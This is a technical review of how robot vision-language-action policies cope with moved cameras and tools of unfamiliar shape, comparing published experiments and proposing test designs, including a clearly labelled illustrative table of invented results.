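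An unmoved wrist camera helps less and less as the scene camera moves further. Heo, Woo and colleagues (*AnyCamVLA*, 2026) left the wrist camera in place and moved the scene camera by small, medium and large amounts, up to 15 cm and 60 degrees. On LIBERO-Long, π0.5 succeeded in 85.6% of episodes with small moves, 46.8% with medium moves and 14.6% with large ones. A plausible reason is that the wrist camera shows little until the hand is near the object, so the policy needs other information to get it there.

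Heo and colleagues then moved only the wrist camera. Average success on the same suite was 28.6%, compared with 49.0% when only the scene camera moved, and a 3 cm shift could halve the success rate. They conclude that π0.5 depends more on its wrist view. They may be right, but the two sets of displacements have no common scale, and each centimetre of movement changes the image much more when the camera is so close to the object.

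A repair that helps when one camera moves can also fail when the other does. GeoAware-VLA replaces the usual image encoder with a network trained to recover three-dimensional geometry from several views. In tests by Heo and colleagues, it scored 86.1% across the four LIBERO suites with a moved scene camera, but 5.2% on LIBERO-Long with a moved wrist camera. LIBERO-Plus moves only the scene camera, so a good camera score there doesn't show whether a policy can handle a moved wrist camera.

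### Is the fault in perception?

If the policy still knows how to do the task and merely misreads the new image, a small correction to its visual side should be enough. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think*, tried exactly this with π0.5. They froze the model and inserted a correction between the image encoder and the rest of the network. The encoder turns each patch of the image into a token, here a list of 2,048 numbers, and the correction rescales and shifts every token in the same way:

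$$\hat F = (1+\gamma)\odot F + \beta.$$

$F$ stands for the tokens, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are each a list of 2,048 adjustable numbers, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. These 4,096 numbers were set using one human demonstration per task in the new visual conditions. Success on new camera viewpoints rose from 48.5% to 87.1%.

A larger correction, with 4.7 million adjustable parameters inside the encoder, reached 90.8%. For comparison, adapting the model much more widely with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices, used 467 million parameters and reached 90.3%.

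It seems unlikely that 4,096 numbers, applied identically to every patch, could contain a new motor skill, so the result is good evidence that the skill survives the move of the camera. It is weaker evidence about where the fault lies. π0.5 saw many robots and cameras in pretraining, and its later layers may still contain conversions for other viewpoints. A small shift in the tokens might then select a better conversion, in which case the encoder was never faulty. A control could freeze the encoder and adapt only the component that produces actions. If that worked equally well, we could infer little about where the fault lies from where the repair was made. Li, Zhang and colleagues report no such test.

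They report that it matters where the correction is applied. When they instead added learnable tokens alongside the existing ones, using 131,000 parameters, average success across changes in camera, lighting, texture and noise was 75.1%. They call this a modest improvement, but their table lists 83.6% for π0.5 without any adaptation.

They also offer a mathematical argument that such corrections restore the policy, but it adds little to the experimental evidence. One of its assumptions is that performance falls solely because the visual tokens have drifted, which is the claim in dispute. The theorem also measures the repair by how close the corrected tokens are to a single average token from the original viewpoint. Setting every entry of $\gamma$ to −1 and $\beta$ to that average would give a perfect result by this measure, but the policy would then receive the same visual input whatever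 was in front of the camera.

In practice, this is recalibration after a known camera move. Someone has to record a demonstration of each task from the new camera position before the robot goes back to work.

### Training on more viewpoints

The most direct repair is to show the model other viewpoints in training. This is easy in a simulator, where the experimenter can replay a recorded demonstration and render it from another camera. Training on the LIBERO-Plus set of more than 20,000 successful episodes raised OpenVLA-OFT's camera score by 37 points, to 92.8%. The model did not become robust in general, however, as its score for changed starting poses rose by less than nine points, to 30.3%.

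The retrained model could not handle every camera change either. Li, Zhang and colleagues tested what appears to be the same model (the lighting and texture scores match to the decimal) on viewpoints from a different benchmark. It succeeded in 88.1% of episodes after small shifts, 65.5% after medium ones and 42.1% after large ones. It averaged 65.2%, compared with 50.3% for an OpenVLA-OFT without the extra training, but did worse on LIBERO-Spatial, with 67.1% against 90.0%. Its 92.8% on LIBERO-Plus was measured with cameras from the same families as the training cameras.

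Heo and colleagues found two more problems when they fine-tuned π0.5 on LIBERO demonstrations re-rendered from new viewpoints. When only one of the ten LIBERO-Long tasks had the extra views, success from new viewpoints fell on the other nine. Success from the original viewpoint also declined as fine-tuning went on, even when all ten tasks had the extra views. Robotics researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

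The *Cross-View* experiments suggest that a policy can learn new camera positions without forgetting the usual one. They started from a π0.5 model trained on ordinary LIBERO data. With the wrist view hidden, it succeeded in 91.1% of episodes from the usual viewpoint and 16.8% of LIBERO-Plus camera tasks. Training on the public LIBERO-Plus camera data raised success on the camera tasks to 74.7% but lowered it to 78.7% from the usual viewpoint. The experimenters then made 338,575 pairs of images, each showing the same instant of a demonstration from the usual camera and a moved one, with the same correct action. Training on these pairs gave 79.8% on the camera tasks and 93.6% from the usual viewpoint. Including the usual view in the training data probably explains much of the difference, though the two datasets also differ in other ways.

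The pairs also allow a more demanding kind of training. At each pass of flow matching, the network predicts a velocity, the direction in which to adjust the provisional movement. Ordinary training compares each prediction with the demonstrated action. The new term compares the two predictions with each other:

$$\mathcal L = \mathcal L_{\text{FM}} + \lambda\,\lVert v_{\text{moved}} - v_{\text{usual}}\rVert^2,$$

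where $\mathcal L_{\text{FM}}$ is the ordinary flow-matching loss, averaged over both views, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the new term. Two images of the same situation should lead to the same movement, and the extra term penalises the network when they don't. It raised the camera score from 79.8% to 87.2%, with the same images and the same number of training steps. Three training runs of each version gave results within about a point of one another, so the gain of 7.4 points is unlikely to be luck.

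As a control, the experimenters compared velocities from images of different situations, and the camera score fell to 25.8%. This confirms that the penalty is not just harmless smoothing. It is weaker evidence about why correct pairs help, because penalising a network for acting differently in different situations would damage almost any policy.

### Correcting the image

Heo and colleagues' method, AnyCamVLA, replaces the policy's input images without changing the policy itself. A network takes the current camera images and the positions of the current and training cameras, then synthesises the views the training cameras would have captured for the policy to use. Synthesising two views takes about 37 milliseconds on a desktop graphics card.

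Their experiment is useful because it compares this method with training on extra viewpoints, using the same tests for both. The table shows success rates in percent across the four LIBERO suites after the scene camera moved.

| Policy | Small shift | Medium shift | Large shift | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 92.4 | 72.2 | 45.0 | 69.9 |
| π0.5 trained on re-rendered viewpoints | 87.6 | 87.9 | 86.2 | 87.2 |
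| π0.5 with AnyCamVLA | 96.4 | 94.8 | 92.5 | 94.5 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 85.2 | 54.9 | 46.2 | 62.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT with AnyCamVLA | 95.2 | 83.8 | 77.8 | 85.6 |

Training on extra viewpoints almost removes the effect of how far the camera moves, but it lowers π0.5's success rate by nearly five points when the camera has hardly moved. AnyCamVLA doesn't cause this drop. It also raised success on LIBERO-Long with a moved wrist camera from 28.6% to 88.6%.

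Redrawing the camera view helps only if the redrawn image is good. On LIBERO-Long, π0.5 averaged 49.0% success without redrawing. A simple warp that treats the whole scene as a flat tabletop lowered this to 31.7%, while projecting the pixels using exact depth measurements raised it to 81.1%. With the view-synthesis network, originally trained on video of real interiors, success was only 33.2%. It rose to 88.6% after Heo and colleagues trained the network further on simulated scenes with LIBERO's robot and camera layout. Those scenes contained none of the test objects, and the extra training needed only images, with no robot actions.

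AnyCamVLA's main requirement is knowing where the cameras are. For handheld cameras, Heo and colleagues obtained the positions from printed markers on the table. If somebody knocks a camera without noticing, the network will base its drawing on the wrong position. The network also has to generate whatever the current cameras cannot see, and Heo and colleagues expect failures when large parts of the scene are hidden or when a single camera is far from the original viewpoint.

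### Correcting the coordinates

Li, Jiang and colleagues propose CamVLA, a model that learns the conversion from camera coordinates to the robot's base coordinates. One part of the network predicts the hand's movement in the camera's coordinates, so that "left" always means left in the image. Another part uses the same image to estimate the camera's pose relative to the robot's base. The software then multiplies the movement by the estimated rotation $R$ and sends the result to the robot. The model needs the true camera poses only during training.

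The CamVLA experiments used training viewpoints every 15 degrees from −90 to 90 around the robot's base, without a wrist camera. The test cameras were placed between these viewpoints, no more than 5 degrees from the nearest one. π0 succeeded in 33.2% of episodes with the usual output and 51.4% with CamVLA. For GR00T N1.7, the success rate rose from 28.4% to 38.4%.

In the same experiment, the ordinary π0 scored only 36.5% on the viewpoints it had trained on, and CamVLA scored 54.4%. Both models lost only about three points on unseen viewpoints, so nearly all of CamVLA's advantage was already present on the familiar ones. CamVLA mainly improves learning from many viewpoints at once. That fits the geometry, because a policy with the usual output has to learn a different conversion for every viewpoint, while CamVLA learns one rule for movement and estimates the camera angle separately.

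Li, Jiang and colleagues also gave CamVLA the true camera pose, which removes the conversion error. With training viewpoints 15 degrees apart, this barely changed the success rate (52.3%). With viewpoints 30 and 45 degrees apart, success fell to 40.0% and 26.3%. They attribute the decline to unfamiliar images, which is consistent with the drop in success when the camera was moved back. Some of the decline may also reflect less training, since they recorded 100 demonstrations for each task and viewpoint, and wider spacing presumably meant fewer demonstrations.

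Another approach is to give the model the cameras' positions and let it learn how to use them. In *G³VLA*, Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) attach to each image patch the direction in which the camera sees it, and let patches from different cameras exchange information according to the cameras' relative positions. They re-rendered the 500 demonstrations of LIBERO-Goal, each from one of 16 viewpoints, trained π0 with and without G³VLA, and tested both versions from eight viewpoints not used in training. Average success was 87.0% with G³VLA and 80.6% without it. At the most extreme viewpoint, which combined a wide turn with a low and distant camera, success was 78.3% with G³VLA and 68.3% without it.

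Peng and colleagues checked whether G³VLA uses the camera data. With ordinary LIBERO cameras, it scored 87.0% with correct data and 83.8% when trained and tested with random data. The latter is slightly below plain π0's 84.6%, so the extra parameters do not explain the gain. Small errors in the data, of up to a centimetre and a degree, lowered the score by less than half a point. They ran these checks only from the usual viewpoints, not from the eight new ones, where the benefit was largest.

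### A weakness of the models or of their training data?

In LIBERO-Plus, π0 succeeds in 15.8% of camera tasks. In the G³VLA experiment, where the same number of demonstrations was spread over 16 viewpoints, the plain π0 baseline reached 80.6% success from viewpoints it had never seen, some of them 110 degrees round to the side. That was only 5.5 points lower than from its training viewpoints. The two tests use different cameras and tasks, so the 65-point gap between them can't be treated as a measured effect, but it is far too wide to fit the idea that VLA models are inherently unable to cope with a moved camera.

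In *LIBERO-Safety*, a π0.5 model trained with randomised cameras also did no worse under view shifts, scoring 60.7% with them and 58.0% without them.

Most of the fragility comes from fine-tuning on a single viewpoint. Varied pretraining did not prevent it in π0.5, but may explain why such a small correction can restore performance. The design of the model also matters. In LIBERO-Plus, π0-Fast loses far less performance than π0 when the camera moves, and both the consistency term and the camera data of G³VLA improved results without any new demonstrations. On RLBench, the ordinary π0 trained on 13 viewpoints and did poorly on all of them, so varied training views can remove the gap between old and new viewpoints and still leave a weak policy. The missing wrist camera may be part of the reason, and the tasks are different too.

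The best repair depends on how the camera is likely to move. If a technician remounts it once, a single new demonstration of each task may be enough. If it moves often but its position can be measured, re-rendering the image did best in a direct comparison and requires no change to the policy. If it drifts unnoticed, the options are to train on varied viewpoints or use a model that estimates the camera's pose itself. The evidence for this last case is the least encouraging. With the widest spacing of training viewpoints, CamVLA's estimate of the camera's orientation was off by 8.3 degrees on average, and CamVLA completed only 21.2% of episodes.

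## How do you build a group of camera viewpoint scenarios?

A camera group changes one parameter of one camera and keeps the robot, the objects and the instruction the same. This is easy in a simulator, because the camera doesn't affect the physics and the same scene can be rendered from anywhere. It is harder to decide which parameter to change, which views the policy should already have been trained on, and whether to let it get the same information from another camera.

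### The parameters of a camera change

Experimenters usually place the scene camera on a sphere around the scene. If $o$ is the centre of the scene, the camera stands at

$$c = o + d\,(\cos\phi\cos\alpha,\ \cos\phi\sin\alpha,\ \sin\phi),$$

where $d$ is its distance, $\alpha$ its azimuth and $\phi$ its elevation (the angle above the horizontal), and it points at $o$. The test's description has to state where $o$ is. Heo and colleagues put it where the camera's line of sight meets the work surface, whereas Li, Jiang and colleagues used the robot's base.

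A camera can also turn on the spot: sideways (yaw), up or down (pitch), or around its own line of sight (roll). LIBERO-Plus varies distance, position on the sphere and orientation over these ranges:

| Change | Range | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the scene's centre | 1.01 to 2.00 times the original | 313 |
| Position on the sphere | 15° to 75° | 992 |
| Orientation at a fixed position | 2° to 10° | 294 |

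The task counts come from *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies*. Changes in the camera's position on the sphere make up 62% of the camera tasks, so they have the most influence on a model's overall camera score.

Fei and colleagues' code reads the camera values from each task's file name and applies them through LIBERO's Problem class, which defines the simulated task. Those values are a better starting point for reproducing a viewpoint than the published ranges, which are ambiguous. Fei and colleagues describe the changes on the sphere as "cones" of 15 to 75 degrees, which could mean the changes in azimuth and elevation or the angle between the old and new lines of sight. These can differ considerably. At an elevation of 45 degrees, changing the azimuth by 60 degrees turns the line of sight by only 41 degrees.

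A degree of one parameter can also change the view more than a degree of another. If a camera one metre away turns by 5 degrees on the spot, the point it aims at moves by about 9 cm. The camera would have to orbit by about 25 degrees to shift an object 20 cm from the orbit's centre by the same distance relative to the camera. The 10-degree limit on orientation therefore allows a larger change than it seems to when compared with the 75-degree limit on position.

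Fei and colleagues list field of view (the angle that the lens takes in) among their camera changes but give no range for it. It is worth testing as a separate group because it can help explain failures that occur when the camera moves back. Narrowing the field of view enlarges the whole image evenly. An experimenter could double the camera's distance and narrow a 45-degree field of view to about 23 degrees, which would return objects at the centre of the scene to their usual size in the image. If the robot's success rate then recovered, the failures were probably caused by the objects appearing too small.

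Finally, the camera may move during the episode. Heo and colleagues let people walk around with three different hand-held cameras, one of them an iPhone, while the robot worked, but they present this test only as a video, without success rates. CamVLA mentions hand-held and drifting cameras as a motivation, but its main experiments reposition the camera and then leave it still. A scenario with a moving camera would need a path, a speed and a starting time, plus two controls, one with the camera fixed at the start of the path and one with it fixed at the end. Without the second control, testers couldn't tell whether a failure came from the motion or from the new position.

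### Between the training views or beyond them

A test view requires interpolation if it lies between viewpoints in the policy's training data, and extrapolation if it lies beyond them. Published designs differ in which of these they test and in which camera they move. *WARP-VLA* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2026) focused mainly on the wrist camera, shifting it by 2, 4 or 6 cm in seven directions, with and without a tilt, for 14 positions at each distance. Its method adds an adapter, a trained correction between a frozen policy's image encoder and the rest of the network.

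| Experiment (in simulation) | Camera moved | Training views | Test views | Other camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Plus, zero-shot | Scene | One | The ranges above | Wrist, unmoved |
| G³VLA | Scene | 16 | 8 beyond the trained range | Wrist, at its usual mount |
| AnyCamVLA | Scene or wrist, never both | One for the policy | Random positions at three levels | Unmoved |
| WARP-VLA | Wrist | One for the policy; offsets up to 6 cm and 10° for the adapter | 2, 4 and 6 cm, tilted by up to 9° | Scene, unmoved |
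| CamVLA | Scene | Every 15° from −90° to 90° | The 5° steps in between | None |

CamVLA's design measures interpolation between training viewpoints. It suits a team that can record demonstrations from all around the table and wants to know how closely to space the cameras, but it gives no information about a camera at 120 degrees. AnyCamVLA's three levels change distance, azimuth and elevation together, so they show how severe a disturbance the policy tolerates but not which parameter lowers its performance. Heo and colleagues move only one camera at a time, so they can at least attribute a drop in performance to that camera.

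The G³VLA experiment tests extrapolation, and its results show that an unfamiliar view isn't always difficult. Peng and colleagues found that plain π0 succeeded in 86.1% of episodes from its training views, 88.5% from a new view 110 degrees to one side, and 78.4% from a new view 110 degrees to the other. The two new cameras had the same elevation and distance, so the gap between them must come from something else, perhaps what the arm and furniture hide on each side. A group of scenarios should therefore move the camera to both sides. Testing a second policy, trained on the test view itself, would also help. If it did badly there too, the view would be poor for any policy, and the first policy's failure would have little to do with generalization.

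The choice of split can reverse the ranking of two training methods. *Cross-View* retrained π0.5 on image pairs from only part of each camera range, with and without a consistency term that penalises different predictions for two views of the same situation. The term helped beyond the trained ranges of azimuth, distance and orientation, most of all for azimuth, but ordinary training did slightly better between trained azimuths. For elevation, where the training pairs contained a change of 8 degrees and the test used 15, the consistency term did worse in both training runs. Averaging over all these views would have hidden the reversals.

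The same test images can also require one model to interpolate and another to extrapolate. Lee and colleagues report that their adapter raises π0.5's average success with a moved wrist camera from 39.2% to 78.3%. All their test offsets lie within the range that the adapter saw in training, while π0.5 without the adapter had seen only one mounting position. The comparison shows that the adapter is useful within that range, but not how it would perform outside it, such as at 8 cm.

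### The unmoved wrist camera

When only the scene camera moves, a policy with a wrist camera still receives one familiar image. It may complete the task using that image alone, so success doesn't show that it can handle the new viewpoint.

*Cross-View* masked the wrist image, and CamVLA left out wrist cameras for the same reason. *Cross-View* applied the mask in both training and testing, because masking only at test time would have added a second unfamiliar input. The tasks remain feasible without a wrist view, since π0.5 with the wrist image masked still succeeded in most episodes from the usual viewpoint.

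Keeping the wrist view tests whether the whole robot still works after someone moves the scene camera, which is what the owner of a two-camera robot needs to know. Masking the wrist view is better for research on viewpoint because it tests whether the policy can act on the moved image. Scores from the two protocols are not comparable. The gap between the consistency method's 87.2% with masking and the retrained OpenVLA-OFT's 92.8% with a wrist view reflects a different model, different training data and an extra camera. The *Cross-View* paper warns against comparing its scores with standard LIBERO-Plus results.

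A team that keeps the wrist view can add a control that replaces the scene camera's image with a black one. If the policy succeeds in 45% of episodes with the black image and 47% with a moved camera, it is probably getting almost no useful information from the moved view. If it does worse with the moved camera than with the black image, the new view is misleading it. The control is imperfect because a black image is also unfamiliar to the policy.

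### One complete group

Suppose the instruction is "put the bowl on the plate" and a cabinet stands at one side of the table. The policy uses only the scene camera, and its demonstrations come from one viewpoint. In the test group, the camera moves around the scene's centre in 10-degree steps from 0 to 60 degrees, at constant distance and elevation.

The experimenter uses the same 50 starting states at every camera angle. The bowl is always 20 cm from the centre, but its position varies between states along a wide arc that the demonstrations also cover. If the bowl were always in the same place, a policy that replays one memorised reach would pass at every angle without using the image. The random seeds also stay the same, including the seed for the noise from which a flow-matching policy generates its movements. The instruction must stay the same too, with no added tag naming the perturbation.

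The *Cross-View* procedure for making image pairs is a good way to check that nothing physical changes between camera angles. It loads a stored state into MuJoCo, LIBERO's physics simulator, renders it from both cameras, and records a hash (a short fingerprint) of the state. The hashes of a starting state should match at all seven angles.

The group has three controls:

- **Original camera:** the episodes at 0 degrees show whether the policy can do the task at all.
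- **Image shift without parallax:** parallax is the way near things move across the image more than distant ones when a camera changes position. To shift the image without it, the experimenter leaves the camera in place, renders a wider picture and cuts the usual-sized image from a point off centre. The bowl and gripper move across the image together, and no new surfaces appear. A small shift moves the bowl by the equivalent of 1 cm on the table, and a large one by 10.4 cm, to match the 30-degree orbit.
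- **Visibility check:** the experimenter replays a successful episode from each starting state and renders it from every test camera, with each pixel labelled by the object it belongs to. A state passes if at least half of the bowl and half of the gripper stay in view until the grasp. Replaying a fixed episode keeps the check independent of what the tested policy does.

Peng and colleagues didn't check visibility frame by frame, and they acknowledge that the object or the goal may be partly outside the image in some low or close views. They report that G³VLA still has a 7.3-point advantage on new viewpoints when they exclude such cases.

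The table shows the group of scenarios with invented results for three policies, each of which fails for a different reason. The predicted miss is the distance between the bowl and where a policy would reach if it still assumed the original camera position. All other figures are episode counts out of 50.

| Scenario | Predicted miss | Visibility check passed | Policy A: old camera position | Policy B: hidden bowl | Policy C: any image change |
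|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° (original camera) | 0 cm | 50 | 48 | 48 | 48 |
| Small image shift | 1.0 cm | 50 | 47 | 47 | 12 |
| Large image shift | 10.4 cm | 50 | 2 | 45 | 7 |
| 10° | 3.5 cm | 50 | 34 | 47 | 10 |
| 20° | 6.9 cm | 50 | 8 | 46 | 8 |
| 30° | 10.4 cm | 50 | 2 | 46 | 7 |
| 40° | 13.7 cm | 14 | 0 | 13 | 5 |
| 50° | 16.9 cm | 9 | 0 | 9 | 6 |
| 60° | 20.0 cm | 50 | 0 | 44 | 4 |

Policy A has a calibration error because it converts image positions into movements as if the camera had not moved. It tolerates the small shift, then fails more often as the predicted miss exceeds the error the gripper can tolerate. Success rates alone make this diagnosis plausible, and the hand's position when the gripper first closes can confirm it. The hand should close near the predicted wrong position, and on the other side of the bowl when the camera turns the other way. A policy that steers by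 comparing the hand with the bowl in each new image might still work after the large shift but start in the wrong direction after an orbit.

The test software can produce the same pattern if it gives the policy a wrong camera position. This is a risk for methods that take the position as an input, such as G³VLA and AnyCamVLA, because software packages differ in the directions they assign to a camera's axes. When Peng and colleagues gave a trained G³VLA random camera data, its average success on LIBERO fell from 87.0% to 79.2%. To catch such errors, the experimenter can use the supplied camera data to calculate where the bowl should appear in the image, then check that the bowl is there.

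Policy B copes with new viewpoints but fails when the cabinet hides the bowl. Its failures cluster in the starting states that did not pass the visibility check, and it succeeds again at 60 degrees, when the bowl comes back into view, whereas a calibration error would persist at the wider angle. The experimenter can test this explanation by making the cabinet invisible in the image but keeping it solid in the physics simulation. Something similar may have happened in the *Cross-View* study, where a real robot arm had to take headphones off a stand. Its failures from new viewpoints clustered around the final alignment, when the thin headband was partly hidden.

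Policy C is sensitive to any change in the image. Its performance drops sharply after an image shift equivalent to 1 cm, which should be harmless, and is then about equally bad at every angle. When it misses, the hand ends up in scattered places rather than near the predicted one. The small-shift control is less informative for a policy trained on randomly cropped images, because it has already learned to ignore small shifts.

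Real policies will often show a mixture. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, π0.5 succeeded in 95.2% of episodes with the wrist camera in its usual place, 90.5% with the camera displaced by 2 cm, 20.9% at 4 cm and 6.1% at 6 cm. A policy like C would already have failed at 2 cm, so π0.5 seems instead to have missed by more as the offset grew, until the error was too large for the gripper to tolerate. This fits the recorded behaviour on a real robot, where the arm approached the right object but did not centre it between the fingers. Lee and colleagues suggest that it was still lining the object up with the camera as it had learned to do with the original mount. But a displaced wrist camera may also lose sight of the gripper, which they say may explain why their own method sometimes opened it too early. Without a visibility check at each offset, the success rates are not enough to determine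 how much of the loss comes from each cause.

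## What happens when a robot is given a tool of unfamiliar shape?

Unlike moving the camera, giving the robot a longer hook changes how its arm must move. A policy can therefore perceive the scene perfectly and still miss if it repeats the movement it learned with a shorter hook.

There is little evidence on how VLA models cope with tools of unfamiliar shape. In a preprint from November 2026, π0.5's success rate on a real robot fell from 22.0% with tools from its demonstrations to 4.7% with tools of new shapes. Most other experiments with unfamiliar tools use other kinds of policy.

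### New object, new appearance or new shape

An "unseen object" can mean a new thing to pick up, as in *APT* (2026), which includes simulated pick-and-place suites with unseen objects and unseen containers. The robot may need a different grip, but it still grasps with its own fingers, which stay in the same place relative to the wrist. Once the robot holds the object, it only has to carry it.

An unfamiliar tool can also be a familiar type of tool with a new appearance, such as a hammer with a red handle instead of a wooden one. The policy has to recognise the hammer, but it can still move the robot's wrist along the same path as before.

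A tool with the same function but a different shape is harder for a robot to use because its functional region (the part that does the work, such as a hook's tip) sits somewhere else relative to the wrist. The wrist has to follow a different path to bring that region to the same target.

*FuncBridge* (Zhou, Wang et al., 2026) calls this functional generalization. It contrasts this with generalization to new members of a familiar category, where it says the underlying motion stays the same. But members of a category can differ in size and geometry, as the paper acknowledges elsewhere, so the motion sometimes has to change there too. For example, if a hammer's handle is 4 cm longer, the old wrist path would bring its head down in the wrong place.

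A better definition uses the tool's geometry instead of its name. A tool's geometry is out-of-distribution if the position or direction of its functional region, relative to the wrist, lies outside the range covered by the source tools (those used in the demonstrations). A new hook that is 15 cm long may therefore be within the training range if the source hooks were 10 to 20 cm long. A familiar tool may also fall outside the range if the robot holds it differently. Gripping a hammer 4 cm nearer the end of its handle moves the head as far from the wrist as lengthening the handle by 4 cm, so a test of shape has to keep the grip fixed.

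### How far the tip would miss

Let $x$ be the position of the wrist, $R$ the rotation matrix that describes its orientation, and $s$ the position of the tool's tip as measured from the wrist. The tip is then at $x + Rs$. If a policy repeats the learned $x$ and $R$ with a tool whose tip is at $s'$ instead, the tip misses by

$$e = \lVert R(s' - s)\rVert = \lVert s' - s\rVert,$$

because a rotation doesn't change lengths. A hook that is 4 cm longer along its shaft puts the tip 4 cm too far. Bending a 15 cm shaft by 20 degrees where the hand holds it moves the tip by $2 \times 15 \times \sin 10° \approx 5.2$ cm.

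With the longer hook, the robot has to keep its wrist 4 cm further back at the same orientation, while with the bent hook it has to turn its wrist back by 20 degrees. Shifting the wrist by 5.2 cm instead would also bring the bent hook's tip to the right place, but the tip would point in the wrong direction, which can matter as much as its position. In one simulated trial in *A²-VLA* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a hook entered a ring correctly but tilted forward, and the ring slid off as the robot lifted it.

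As with a moved camera, a policy that adjusted its motion with each new image could correct these errors, as long as the tool's tip stayed in view.

### Testing π0.5 with real tools

Zhou, Huang and colleagues used a two-armed robot with three cameras and gave it three tasks:

- **Ring:** use a tool to move a keyring from the left peg to the rightmost one.
- **Sand:** slice through sand with the tool's edge and put the cut portion in a bowl.
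- **Plate:** use a tool to take a plate from a rack and place it on the top level.

The ring task had 10 source tools, the sand task had 12 and the plate task had 5, with 10 human-controlled demonstrations for each tool. The tasks also had 10, 10 and 5 unseen tools, respectively, with no demonstrations. The VLA policies attempted each task 50 times with source tools and 50 times with unseen tools, using a randomly chosen tool each time.

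Besides plain π0.5, the experimenters trained versions that also received a description of the tool's functional region. In one version, people supplied the descriptions for both training and testing. In the full A²-VLA system, an agent built on GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose OpenAI model, inferred the descriptions and tested its guesses in a simulated copy of the scene. Another version skipped the simulated tests. The experimenters also had GPT-6 Astra control the wrist directly, without a VLA model, in 20 episodes per task and tool set.

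The table shows success rates in percent, first with source tools and then with unseen ones.

| Policy | Ring | Sand | Plate | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 34 → 10 | 12 → 0 | 20 → 4 | 22.0 → 4.7 |
| π0.5 with human-supplied regions | 64 → 54 | 48 → 40 | 50 → 48 | 54.0 → 47.3 |
| Full A²-VLA | 52 → 46 | 42 → 26 | 44 → 34 | 46.0 → 35.3 |
| A²-VLA without simulated tests | 40 → 28 | 34 → 20 | 32 → 18 | 35.3 → 22.0 |
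| GPT-6 Astra alone | 20 → 25 | 35 → 30 | 25 → 20 | 26.7 → 25.0 |

Plain π0.5 succeeded in 33 of 150 episodes with source tools and 7 of 150 with unseen ones. It never completed the sand task with an unseen tool. When humans supplied the regions, the same backbone succeeded 81 times with source tools and 71 times with unseen ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Why did it fail with the new tools?

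The unseen tools might simply have been harder to use. The other rows of the table make this unlikely, since clumsier tools should have hurt every policy. GPT-6 Astra alone did about equally well with both sets, and π0.5 with human-supplied regions kept 88% of its success, whereas plain π0.5 kept 21%. (Shares are more informative than points here, because a policy that starts at 22% can't lose more than 22 points.)

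The arm seems able to make the movements that the new tools require, since π0.5 made them fairly often once it had a description of the tool's functional region. Before that, it probably lacked information about the tool's geometry.

The description consists of 12 numbers in the robot's base coordinates. Three give the position of the functional region, and three give a direction, such as the side on which a hook opens. The other six describe an axis, such as the line of a cutting edge. An edge has no front or back, so the unit vectors $t$ and $-t$ along it describe the same edge. Zhou, Huang and colleagues therefore use the matrix $tt^\top$, which is the same for both and has six distinct entries. The software updates the description from the robot's joint angles and how the tool is attached, and the policy receives the latest values each time it predicts an action chunk.

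The 12 numbers give the policy two kinds of information, which part of the tool to use and exactly where that part is at the moment, and the experiment cannot separate their effects. A policy that could recognise a hook's tip in the image but not judge its position in space would benefit from the numbers as much as one that could not identify which end to use. One way to distinguish these cases would be to mark the tip in the camera image without giving its coordinates.

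The descriptions also raised success with familiar tools, from 22.0% to 54.0%. Plain π0.5 had evidently not learned to use even its source tools well, perhaps because ten demonstrations per tool are too few. The policies that used descriptions also had extra training in predicting the future path of the functional region. A tenth of their data consisted of synthetic examples in which the region starts out of place and the arm brings it back to the demonstrated path, which gave them direct practice at compensating for a displaced tip. The version with human-supplied regions probably had this training too, in which case its advantage over plain π0.5 doesn't come from the descriptions alone.

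More than half of the episodes with unseen tools failed even when people supplied the regions. Zhou, Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the VLA model may not follow a correct description. The success rate fell by 12 points when the agent had to find the regions itself, and by another 13 without its simulated tests.

The low baseline is the most serious limitation, since plain π0.5 failed in 78% of episodes even with its source tools. The results also come from a preprint by one laboratory, with one robot and one backbone. The unseen tools were different objects from the source tools, but it is unclear how far their functional regions lay outside the training range. Success rates alone are not enough to tell whether π0.5 missed by the difference in tool length, as it would if it replayed the same wrist path, or failed in some other way.

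### Unfamiliar tools without a VLA model

FuncBridge is a larger test of new tool shapes, but none of its policies is a VLA model. Its simulated benchmark has ten tools and three functions: hitting a cube, sweeping a cylinder and hooking a ball. In the main experiment, the experimenters trained the policies on robot demonstrations with a hammer, a pickaxe, a T-shaped object and a mustard bottle. They then tested the policies with a scoop, a shoe and a book, making 90 attempts for each combination of tool and function. An attempt counted as a success only if the designated point on the tool did the hitting, sweeping or hooking.

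The FuncBridge method uses two networks. The first predicts how seven points will move across the camera image: the tool's working point, the target, and five other points on the tool. The second turns the predicted paths into robot actions. With the three unseen tools, FuncBridge averaged 36% at hitting, 45% at sweeping and 23% at hooking. The best of three comparison policies on each function reached 17%, 30% and 14%, respectively.

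Those comparison policies also received the starting positions of the working point and the target. At first sight this conflicts with A²-VLA, where information about the functional region made such a difference. A further experiment on hitting suggests an explanation. Zhou, Wang and colleagues gave the same kind of action network different forms of guidance:

| Guidance | Success at hitting with unseen tools (%) |
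|---|---|
| None | 9 |
| Still image marking where to grip and where to strike | 20 |
| Full video of the tool in use | 23 |
| The same video with only the tool and target visible | 32 |
| Paths of the seven points | 49 |

Telling the robot which part of the tool to strike with helped somewhat, and telling it where that part should be at each moment helped much more. The description in A²-VLA also tracks the functional region as it moves, rather than giving only its starting position. The 49% success rate came from using paths that the experimenters had extracted from successful demonstrations, so the robot was given part of the answer in advance. When the first network predicted the paths, success was 36%.

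Finding the right part of the tool may be the easier half of the problem. When GPT-6 Astra, rather than a person, chose the working point and the target, FuncBridge's success rate at hitting fell only from 36% to 31%. Some of GPT-6 Astra's errors were odd, such as choosing to strike with the top side of a book.

Training the action network on more tools also helped, but the gain was small beyond four. Average success at hitting with the same three unseen tools was 16% after training on one tool, 36% after four and 39% after seven.

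Zhou, Wang and colleagues report no success rates for the four training tools, so FuncBridge cannot show how much of the failure is due to shape. They kept the "unseen" scoop, shoe and book out of the robot demonstrations, but do not claim to have kept them out of the videos used to train the path-prediction network, so those videos may show all three in use.

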